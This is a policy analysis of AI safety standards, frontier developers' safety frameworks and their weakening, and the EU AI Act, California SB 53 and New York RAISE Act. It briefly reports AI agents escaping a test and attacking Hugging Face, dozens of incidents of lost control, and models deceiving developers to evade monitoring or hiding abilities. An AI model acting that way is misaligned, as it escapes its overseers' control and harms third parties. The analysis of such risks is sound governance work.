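Standards bodies work by consensus, which is slow compared with AI companies' release schedules. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its first supporting standard appeared almost two years later. The European committee responsible had published 18 documents and had 35 in development, according to a 2026 count on Luxembourg's government quality website, Portail Qualité.

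Late standards, which were meant to help companies comply with the AI Act, contributed to a delay in the law itself. In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) records. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), mentions the late standards as one reason that compliance had become a heavier burden than expected.

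Defenders can reply that a good procedure doesn't need rewriting for every model. The requirement to assess foreseeable misuse makes as much sense for a model released in 2026 as for one released in 2023. This requirement lasts partly because it is general, and a limit on how often attacks may succeed would need revising much more often.

Standards bodies can also move faster when pressed. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* announced that AI standards could skip the formal vote if the earlier consultation went well. Comments from the consultation would then be left for the next edition. According to the law firm CMS, several members of the technical committee warned that the faster process could undermine consensus. Consensus is one of the main reasons to trust a standard, so speeding up this way could reduce that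 trust.

Critics also object that companies have too much say over the rules they will have to follow. Companies can afford to send experts to years of meetings, and they know the technology best. The European Ombudsman received a complaint about how transparent the European process was and whether the committee had a suitable mix of experts.

Industry doesn't write the standards alone. The European consumer organisation ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), and the Commission reviews a standard before giving it legal effect. These are useful checks on the European standards, though they don't show how much influence consumer groups have when they disagree with companies. A consumer group also can't do much about the level of risk if the finished standard lets each company choose its own.

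## Company rules for when to stop, and how competition rewrote them, 2023 to early 2026

Frontier developers have also set limits for themselves in their safety frameworks. The early frameworks went further than the White House pledges by specifying a condition under which the company would stop.

Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) describes the design as a set of "if-then" commitments:

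1. *Capability threshold.* Anthropic would test whether a model had reached a dangerous level of ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon.
2. *Required safeguards.* If it had, Anthropic needed stricter protections against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. It called each set of protections an AI Safety Level, or ASL. ASL-3 was for more capable models than ASL-2.
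3. *Pause.* If the protections weren't ready, Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". Scaling means training larger and more capable models.

Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger quoted that promise to a critic who thought the policy didn't make clear when the company would stop. Mowshowitz reprints the exchange in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

The company imagined earlier needed six weeks to retrain a risky model, while its rival launched in two. It could follow ISO/IEC 42001 and release the model anyway. Under Anthropic's rule, it would have had to wait if the model had crossed a threshold. The rule also covered training, so it could in principle slow both the race to release products and the race to build stronger models.

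But Anthropic chose the thresholds, ran the tests and could rewrite the policy. The promise to pause was also vaguest for the models that would be most dangerous, because Anthropic found it hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away and left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined.

### Seoul and the frameworks that followed

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. A few days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. They also promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

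The Seoul commitments covered more of the major rivals than the White House pledges did. The signatories included xAI, France's Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai. But each company set its own thresholds and faced no penalty for missing the deadline. Mistral and Z.ai still hadn't published frameworks in June 2026, about 16 months after the deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

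OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model with "Critical" capability could open new routes to such harm, and OpenAI must also have safeguards during development.

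The first threshold therefore does little to slow the race to train models. OpenAI can keep developing a High model while it works on the safeguards for release. An internal safety group reviews those safeguards, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

Google DeepMind's framework links dangerous capabilities to levels of security, and the company later expanded it to cover risks from manipulation, misaligned models and internal use. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which body inside the company could stop a launch without executives' agreement. One of the institute's reviewers concluded that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the promises to pause made in earlier versions of the framework.

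### Clauses about competitors

Several frameworks contain a competitor clause, which lets a company relax its safeguards in response to rivals' actions or makes a promise conditional on those actions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, traces how Anthropic's clause changed. OpenAI added a competitor clause in April 2025.

| Date | Framework | What a rival has to do | What the company may then do |
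|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic, version 1 | Create an "extreme emergency", for example by scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe is likely and imminent | Loosen its own restrictions |
| October 2024 | Anthropic, version 2 | Pass one of Anthropic's thresholds, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its safeguards, while making the case to the US government for regulation |
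| April 2025 | OpenAI | Develop or release a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | Adjust its safeguards, subject to conditions |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, version 3 | Nothing | Keep to a lower set of safeguards, unless it has a clear lead or its rivals adopt stronger ones |

In 2023, Anthropic could set aside its promise only if a reckless rival was on course to cause a disaster. A year later, it could do so if an ordinary competitor had weaker safeguards, even if that competitor hadn't yet crossed the threshold.

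OpenAI's clause is stricter than Anthropic's second version. OpenAI promises to confirm rigorously that the situation has changed, to say publicly that it is adjusting its requirements, and to check that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also remain more protective than the rival. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes the full text, which says this last condition is meant "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". Critics still objected to the clause when it appeared, Fortune (2025) reported.

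A clause like this can make it safer for a careful company to promise anything. In the two-company example, a company that waits while its rival rushes gets only 1. If it can switch to rushing once it notices, it gets closer to 3. The clause can also discourage the rival from rushing, because the rival would then get about 3 instead of 8, which is less than the 6 it would get if both waited. This works only if the careful company would in fact wait if its rival did, and if it can see what the rival is doing.

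The same clause can let standards fall in steps, because it only requires a company to stay more protective than a rival, and the least careful rival can lower its own standards. Suppose companies A, B and C block 95, 90 and 60 per cent of dangerous requests. B cites C's model and cuts its own rate to 70 per cent. A then cites B and cuts to 75 per cent. Both are still more protective than the rival they cited. C is now 10 points behind the next company instead of 30, so it can drop to 50 per cent and still look less of an outlier than it did at the start. A and B can then cite C again and make further cuts.

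OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent some of this, though how much depends on the kind of danger. If an attacker can use C's model instead of B's, relaxing B's safeguard adds little risk. Accidents are different, because C's carelessness doesn't make A's model any safer. If C's model has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster and A's has an independent chance of 1 per cent, the total risk is 10.9 per cent. If A relaxes its precautions until its own chance is 5 per cent, the total rises to 14.5 per cent.

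### How Anthropic dropped the pause

The if-then rule had an effect when Anthropic first had to follow it. In May 2025 the company activated its ASL-3 safeguards, including filters that screen users' requests and the model's answers for help with biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to develop these filters, and that it could put the safeguards in place at a reasonable cost without waiting for anyone else.

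By then Anthropic had loosened parts of the policy. According to Anthropic's page of updates (2026), the company finished one round of tests three days late in 2024 and then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. Hubinger had cited what appears to be the same promise as evidence that the policy would halt scaling beyond ASL-3. In May, the month it activated the ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders.

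Anthropic gave technical reasons for these changes, and some are convincing. For example, testing every three months left staff less time to improve the tests. Still, each of the three changes made the policy easier to comply with.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0. It had told the public that it would not build or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had measures to keep the risks acceptable. Williams and Freund found that the new version removed this language and the implied promise to pause even if other developers did not.

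The main reason Anthropic gave was competition. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. It argues that if one paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on advanced models. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

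Anthropic also acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen". Version 2 already allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a careless rival caught up, so it didn't need a new policy for that case. Version 3.0 mainly changed Anthropic's obligations to the public before a rival caught up.

Anthropic gave three other reasons:

- *Unclear tests.* Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests didn't prove that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.
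- *Politics.* It had hoped that governments would act as models reached dangerous thresholds, but the American government had given priority to competitiveness and growth.
- *Safeguards beyond one company's reach.* The research organisation RAND had judged that the highest level of security for model weights was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

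Williams and Freund add that the old rule gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because that could require a very expensive safeguard or a pause. A similar problem had come up two weeks earlier. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing the threshold would have required the company to make a documented case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept only a much higher one. The timing was convenient for Anthropic, although it did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

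### What replaced it

Version 3.0 divides the old promises into what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to keep its ASL-3 protections or better ones. The stronger security needed to stop hackers working for a government is now only a recommendation for the industry, one that Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone.

The company also has to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that are "not hard commitments" and on which it grades itself. By early April it had met two of them by launching ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Both goals are easier to achieve than the safeguards they are meant to lead to.

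Risk Reports, due every three to six months, are probably the most useful addition. In them, Anthropic must explain why the benefits of its models justify the dangers. The reports also cover models used only internally if those models add significant risk, so the reports are relevant to the race to train models. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risks that rivals already create, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

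An outside reviewer has to examine a report only if it covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has removed a lot from the public version. In version 3.0, a highly capable model is one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they publish their conclusions, but they can't block a release. Anthropic was running trial reviews in February, before any of its models required one.

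Appendix A of the policy contains what remains of the promise to wait:

| What Anthropic knows | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its highly capable model | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To match their overall level of safety, delaying if necessary |
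| Strong evidence that a competitor has a better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of this requires Anthropic to delay in a close race against even one careless rival, or when it can't tell how careful a rival is. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell. When it is ahead, it has to wait only as long as its lead lasts. Similarly, in Armstrong and colleagues' model of the AI race, the leader can take only as many precautions as its lead allows.

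Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals didn't keep up, whereas it now starts with weaker ones and raises them if rivals do. This matters most if other companies copy the policy. Two companies with the 2024 clause would both start by waiting, and would continue until one saw the other cut corners. Two companies with the 2026 clause could both rush indefinitely, each ready to be more careful once it had strong evidence that the other was. In Fernández Domingos and Han's simulations, the opening move mattered in the same way for players that copied others.

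Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that the company could still pause when the policy didn't require it. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, which makes it harder for management to choose a friendly reviewer. Version 3.3 rewrote the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons.

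Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) was more mixed. Anthropic now has to disclose when it removes material from a public Risk Report. But it only has to show the complete report to 200 employees, instead of everyone with ordinary clearance, so fewer people are in a position to object.

Anthropic also changed the threshold for automated research twice. In version 3.4, a model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress roughly doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automation. Anthropic wouldn't count progress as dramatically faster if AI tools were only making up for a slowdown elsewhere. This makes some sense, because the threshold is meant to detect progress that feeds on itself, but it also means that AI could do a very large share of the research without triggering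 the stronger requirements. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Many people had understood the pause as binding. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast", a reference to Odysseus, who had himself tied up so he couldn't give in to the Sirens. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic benefited from this impression and made little effort to correct it. He also argues that breaking the promise makes it harder for companies to coordinate later with each other and with governments.

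Hubinger replied that he had only said the policy made clear where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them. His reply is literally consistent with a policy the company could always revise. But he had answered the critic by pointing to a commitment to pause, and a reader would reasonably have concluded that Anthropic expected to keep that commitment.

Williams and Freund were less troubled, partly because the competitor clause had always made the pause conditional and partly because they already doubted that Anthropic would stop. Their argument is less persuasive for people who relied on the September 2023 version of the policy. The clause then applied only in an extreme emergency, so those readers had good reason to think that ordinary competition wouldn't release Anthropic from its promise. Anyone who read the October 2024 version carefully had less reason to be surprised.

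The critics mostly don't argue that Anthropic should have kept the rule. Habryka, who wants the company to stop scaling, called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought it right to abandon it, but said Anthropic should still be held accountable. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had to break the rule. Williams and Freund compare three courses the company could have taken:

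- keep the promise and actually pause, which in its view would have put less careful companies in front
- keep the promise and use the competitor clause, which would have tempted it to describe its extra contribution to the danger as small even when it wasn't
- drop the promise openly and publish more about the risks.

They prefer the last, and their view of version 3.0 improved as they studied it, because Anthropic hadn't weakened any existing safeguard. They still expect it to make Anthropic more likely to release an unacceptably dangerous model. If Anthropic admitted in a Risk Report that the danger was too high, the admission would attract much less attention than a pause, or than a release that plainly broke a promise.

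They also found that Anthropic was campaigning too little for rules that bind everyone, given its own argument that no company can realistically be careful alone. They thought it could also have made more commitments that didn't depend on its rivals, such as a minimum number of staff working on the goals in its roadmap.

It was better for Anthropic to admit that it wouldn't keep a promise than to give a false assurance, especially for rivals and governments deciding how much to rely on it. But the episode is fairly clear evidence that such a rule does not hold when it becomes too burdensome, because Anthropic kept the rule while the safeguards were manageable and rewrote it when it expected to be unable to implement the next ones.

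### Does good practice spread?

Anthropic had hoped that its policy would start a "race to the top". The argument was that a visibly careful company attracts researchers who worry about AI, customers who want a dependable product, and good publicity. Its rivals then copy its safeguards to avoid losing out. In the two-company example, this would raise the reward for waiting or reduce the reward for rushing alone. If the effect were large enough, companies would choose to be careful even without a penalty for rushing.

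Frameworks did spread. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced one by November 2025. According to Anthropic, some companies also introduced filters like its own against biological weapons, so they copied at least one costly safeguard as well as the written frameworks.

It's less clear that companies adopted these frameworks because they were competing to look careful. Over half of the 12 companies announced theirs in 2025, the year of the Seoul deadline. The Future of Life Institute notes that five companies published or expanded their frameworks as deadlines under American and European law approached, and OpenAI wrote a separate governance framework in 2026 around its regulatory obligations. Anthropic counts the new laws as a success for its policy, because they require the kind of document it pioneered. That may well be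 true, but in that case the pressure on its rivals came from governments.

Companies also copied the general form of a framework more readily than any particular limit. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that companies' frameworks differ in where they set thresholds, how often they require testing, and how they respond when a model is too dangerous. Some responses include deleting the model, while others only pause development. Weaker practices can spread as better ones do. OpenAI added its competitor clause six months after Anthropic broadened its own, though the order doesn't prove that one led to the other. In the 12 frameworks Zhu followed, most changes weakened or removed a commitment.

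The argument also has a problem with timing. Recruits and customers respond to a promise when a company makes it, but the sacrifice comes later, when the company has to keep it. Anthropic's pledge to pause could improve its reputation for more than two years without requiring a pause. The race to the top would work for promises of this kind only if recruits and customers left when a company went back on one. Williams and Freund report that some people have lost trust in Anthropic's commitments, but it's hard to tell whether this has hurt the company.

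The most recent independent ratings suggest that no company is close to the top of the grading scale. For the July 2026 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute had seven outside experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June.

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety framework, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− |
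| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | C− |
| Z.ai | D | D− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D− |
| xAI | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | F |

If careful companies were leading the others to improve, the gap between them should be narrowing. Of the eight companies in both editions, only Meta improved, while four got worse, three of them from the bottom half of the table. This is weak evidence against such an effect, because it covers only about half a year and the institute had added two indicators, on serious incidents and military use, that could have lowered some grades.

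More worryingly for the argument, the experts found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or cancelled promises to pause, some by making the promise depend on competitors. One expert wrote that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic's framework still received the best grade because the others were less detailed.

The index has biases. The Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of its reviewers share that concern, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that publish their models' weights, because their customers can add their own safety controls. The grades also depend heavily on what companies disclose, so they partly measure openness. But the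 finding about pauses is based on the wording of public documents, which anyone can check.

The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the index was already influencing discussions inside companies, and that more than half of them had answered its latest survey, compared with almost none at first. If he is right, this is a small example of publicity working as proponents of the race-to-the-top argument expect. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer, and three of the four received failing grades.

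## Laws that turn company promises into duties, 2024–2026

In February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, California's SB 53 already required large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. Anthropic could still make the change because the law lets a company rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the new version and gives a reason. New York's RAISE Act works in much the same way, letting the state fine a company for departing from promises the company wrote itself. The European Union's AI Act also relies on frameworks that companies write, but it adds duties that a company can't remove by rewriting its framework.

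### What the three laws require

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Companies offering general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties for the most advanced models | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; fines only above $500 million in annual revenue | Developers of frontier models built, released or operating in New York; heaviest duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
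| What they must disclose | Technical documents, a copyright policy, a summary of training content | A safety framework, a report with each new model, serious incidents | A safety framework, other disclosures, safety incidents |
| Who enforces it | The European Commission's AI Office | The state attorney general | The attorney general and the Department of Financial Services |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
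| In force | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models that pose a "systemic" risk, and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses one. These developers must address risks involving cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and fundamental rights, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

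A voluntary Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties. Under its safety and security chapter, a company writes a framework and sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code that summer. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it must show in some other way that it meets the same legal duties. Xinhua counts 180 or more signatories of a European code in 2026, but that is a different code, on labelling AI-generated content.

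SB 53 is more explicit about frameworks. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish one. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the security of its model weights. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. But it doesn't specify where thresholds should be, how good safeguards should be, or when a company should stop.

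When it releases a new model, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. Models it uses only internally get less scrutiny. The company normally sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from these models every three months, but the public can't see it. Still, this goes further than the White House pledges, which had nothing comparable for the race to train models.

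SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers. Before the law, insiders who reported a broken voluntary promise had little legal protection. Departing from a framework is now illegal, so staff who manage the risk of serious incidents can report it to the attorney general, and the company may not retaliate against them.

Legislators weakened SB 53 before passing it. They cut the largest fine from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and kept assessments of internal models out of public view, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. They also narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, so losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is hurt. A model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring can count without an injury, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The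 attack on Hugging Face apparently injured nobody, so it's unclear whether OpenAI had to report it. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but a month after the attack it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

New York's law went through a similar process. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it close to California's law. They cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. Large developers must still "implement,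 publish, and adhere to" a framework, according to the law firm Davis Polk. One potentially important difference is that New York's Department of Financial Services can write detailed rules, which could fill in some of what the law leaves vague.

### The incentive to promise less

If a company can be fined for breaking a promise, it has a reason to promise less. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to promise six weeks of outside testing for every model. The promise is worth 3 to it, because customers and recruits would trust the developer more. There is a 50 per cent chance that a rival will be close behind when the next model is ready, and keeping the promise would then mean a loss of 10. Breaking it would mean a loss of 2 in reputation.

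Without a law, the developer makes the promise and breaks it whenever a rival is close. It gains 3 in trust and has a 0.5 chance of losing 2 by breaking the promise, so its average gain is 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 2. If a law adds an expected fine of 10, the developer would lose 12 by breaking the promise and 10 by keeping it, so it would keep it. But the average gain from making the promise would then be 3 − 0.5 × 10 = −2, so the developer won't make it. It might promise two weeks of testing instead. If that promise earns 2 in trust and keeping it means a loss of 3 when a rival is close, the average gain is 2 − 0.5 × 3 = 0.5, and the developer makes the promise and keeps it.

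The public isn't necessarily worse off, because the six-week promise failed in the situation it was meant for and the two-week promise holds. The developer can also still test for six weeks when no rival is near. But nothing in SB 53 stops the developer from cutting the promise to a day, or replacing it with a statement that it will test as it sees fit.

If the expected fine is 1, breaking the six-week promise costs 3, much less than the 10 it costs to wait. The developer then promises six weeks and breaks that promise, as it did without a law. A small fine therefore does little to weaken promises or improve testing.

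It's hard to tell whether companies have weakened their frameworks for this reason. Anthropic removed its pledge to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but it blamed competition and American politics, and it had been loosening the policy since 2024. Most of the changes Zhu found also weakened the frameworks, but some companies made revisions well before any of these laws applied to them.

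SB 53 makes it harder to weaken a promise quietly. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish and justify the change within 30 days. Zhu found that developers often left such changes out of their own accounts of their revisions, and in California that could now bring a fine. On paper, the European law also limits how far a company can weaken its promises. A developer of a systemic-risk model must assess and reduce the risk whatever its framework contains, so the AI Office can object to a framework that is too weak as well as to a breach of it.

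### Fines compared with a month's lead

California's largest fine for one violation is $1 million. A hypothetical developer with annual revenue of $50 billion would take in that much about every ten and a half minutes, and the smallest company that California can fine, with revenue of just over $500 million, would do so in less than 18 hours. The largest European fine is 3 per cent of annual revenue, or about 11 days of sales, which would be $1.5 billion for the hypothetical developer.

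The value of a month's lead is much less certain. If launching a month early raises the developer's sales by 5 per cent for that month only, the developer gains about $208 million. The largest European fine is 7.2 times as much, so the expected fine would exceed the gain if the developer thought it had more than a 14 per cent chance of paying. To exceed the same gain, California would have to prove 209 violations and collect the full fine for each. SB 53 doesn't define how to count violations, so a court might find many in one careless launch, but finding 209 would require a very broad reading of the law.

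If the month's lead wins the developer customers who stay, and raises its sales by 10 per cent for a year, the gain is $5 billion. That is more than the European fine of $1.5 billion, even if the fine is certain to be imposed. A lead in training could be worth still more if it compounds.

These calculations overstate the gain, because they count extra sales without subtracting the cost of serving new customers. They also overstate the fines, since a regulator can impose less than the maximum, and SB 53 ties the amount to the severity of the violation. More importantly, neither American law penalises a developer for launching early if it follows its own framework.

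### The first alleged breaches

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for such a model and that OpenAI hadn't applied them. The safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

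OpenAI answered that they were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one couldn't. It conceded that its wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test of such independence, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode read the same documents and didn't find them ambiguous. The attorney general's office wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation, and it doesn't appear to have taken any public action over the release.

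OpenAI may have been right about what it meant, but a company that writes its own rule also interprets it first, and can weaken a promise by reading it narrowly, without revising it. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should at least have clarified the wording before the launch.

The second accusation is harder to explain as a difference of interpretation. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal duties. In it, the company promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories, including loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI then released GPT-5.6, in preview and final versions, and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them. OpenAI had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which has no category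 for loss of control. In July, between the first and last of these releases, OpenAI's models had escaped from a test and attacked another company.

OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It described the newer document as an explanation of how its existing practices fit the regulations, which suggests it didn't regard the tiers as a separate promise. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, pointed out how little the law requires: "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are."

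This case shows that publication duties can help outsiders. Anyone could compare the framework with the reports on the models and see that the tiers were missing, whereas the public learned of OpenAI's shortened tests in 2025 only through leaks. But only the attorney general can sue under SB 53.

On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The suit relies on California's older laws against unfair competition and public nuisances, cited at the head of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment. It attributes this to a culture that put "growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", as Johnson (2026) reports in *California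 sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*. If Bonta can prove that, it will be stronger evidence than the leaked emails are that pressure to move fast weakened OpenAI's precautions.

OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has found. It also said that since the attack it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The first point may well be true, but it's a poor defence of OpenAI's own monitoring.

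The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during tests, though it had publicly disclosed only 27. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two entities would owe $400,000 in total, which would hardly matter to OpenAI. The state's other requests might matter more. It wants court orders to change how OpenAI operates and to make the company surrender any profits from the alleged violations. In the two-company example, taking away the profit from rushing would remove the reason to rush, although it would be difficult to work out how much OpenAI earned from a badly monitored test.

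A state can also learn about incidents by investigating. If the figures are right, California officials heard of about three times as many incidents as OpenAI had told the public. They had served a subpoena in September as part of an investigation into incidents involving OpenAI and its models, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). But Bonta accuses OpenAI of answering mostly with public material and redacted messages.

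### What an order adds to a fine

Since 2 August 2026, the European AI Office has had stronger powers than either American state. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, tell a company to fix a problem and restrict the model's sale in the EU, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). A company can decide that an early launch is worth a fine, but if sales are restricted, it can't sell the model in the EU until the regulator is satisfied, however profitable the launch would be, unless it is willing to defy the order.

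A regulator's order to hold back a model also doesn't depend on what the company promised. If two developers' models have the same dangerous flaw, the regulator can hold back both, even if only one developer's framework forbids the release. Disclosure can reveal the flaw to customers and rivals, but the model stays on sale while they decide what to do about it.

Europe's version has gaps. The company could still sell the model in other markets and use it to help build the next one. The AI Office also has to discover the danger in time, and *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the new powers began. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), a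 report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes three new channels for the public, companies that build on the models, and whistleblowers to complain to the Office. The Office doesn't appear to have fined a frontier developer or ordered a model off the market yet.

### Objections to binding rules

Legislation is slow. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but nobody can enforce it until January 2027. California's SB 53 took effect about a year after it was introduced, partly because it left the technical details to the companies. California also has its Department of Technology recommend updates to the law's definitions every year. Both choices help the law keep up with the technology, but the first lets companies choose their own limits. Giving an agency the power to write rules, as New York has done, might be a better compromise, since the agency can change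 a threshold without a new law.

But an agency can come to serve the companies it regulates, and a small office that depends on developers for information and expertise would be especially vulnerable. Companies can also influence a law before an agency exists. The trade group Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed SB 53, according to an analysis for the California Assembly, and other business groups wanted amendments, while Anthropic supported the bill. It's unclear how far lobbying explains the smaller fines. Under a voluntary scheme, though, companies write all the rules and judge their own compliance, so the risk of capture is more a reason to design regulators carefully than to rely on promises. Having several regulators also helps, because a company is less likely to capture all of them.

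Many opponents of regulation worry most that Chinese companies could catch up if American law slows American ones. In the two-company example, an outside rival could double the penalty needed to make both companies wait, but only if waiting exposed them to that rival more than rushing did. European law avoids part of the problem by covering any company that offers its model in the EU, wherever the company is based, but it can't stop a Chinese developer from training models for use at home.

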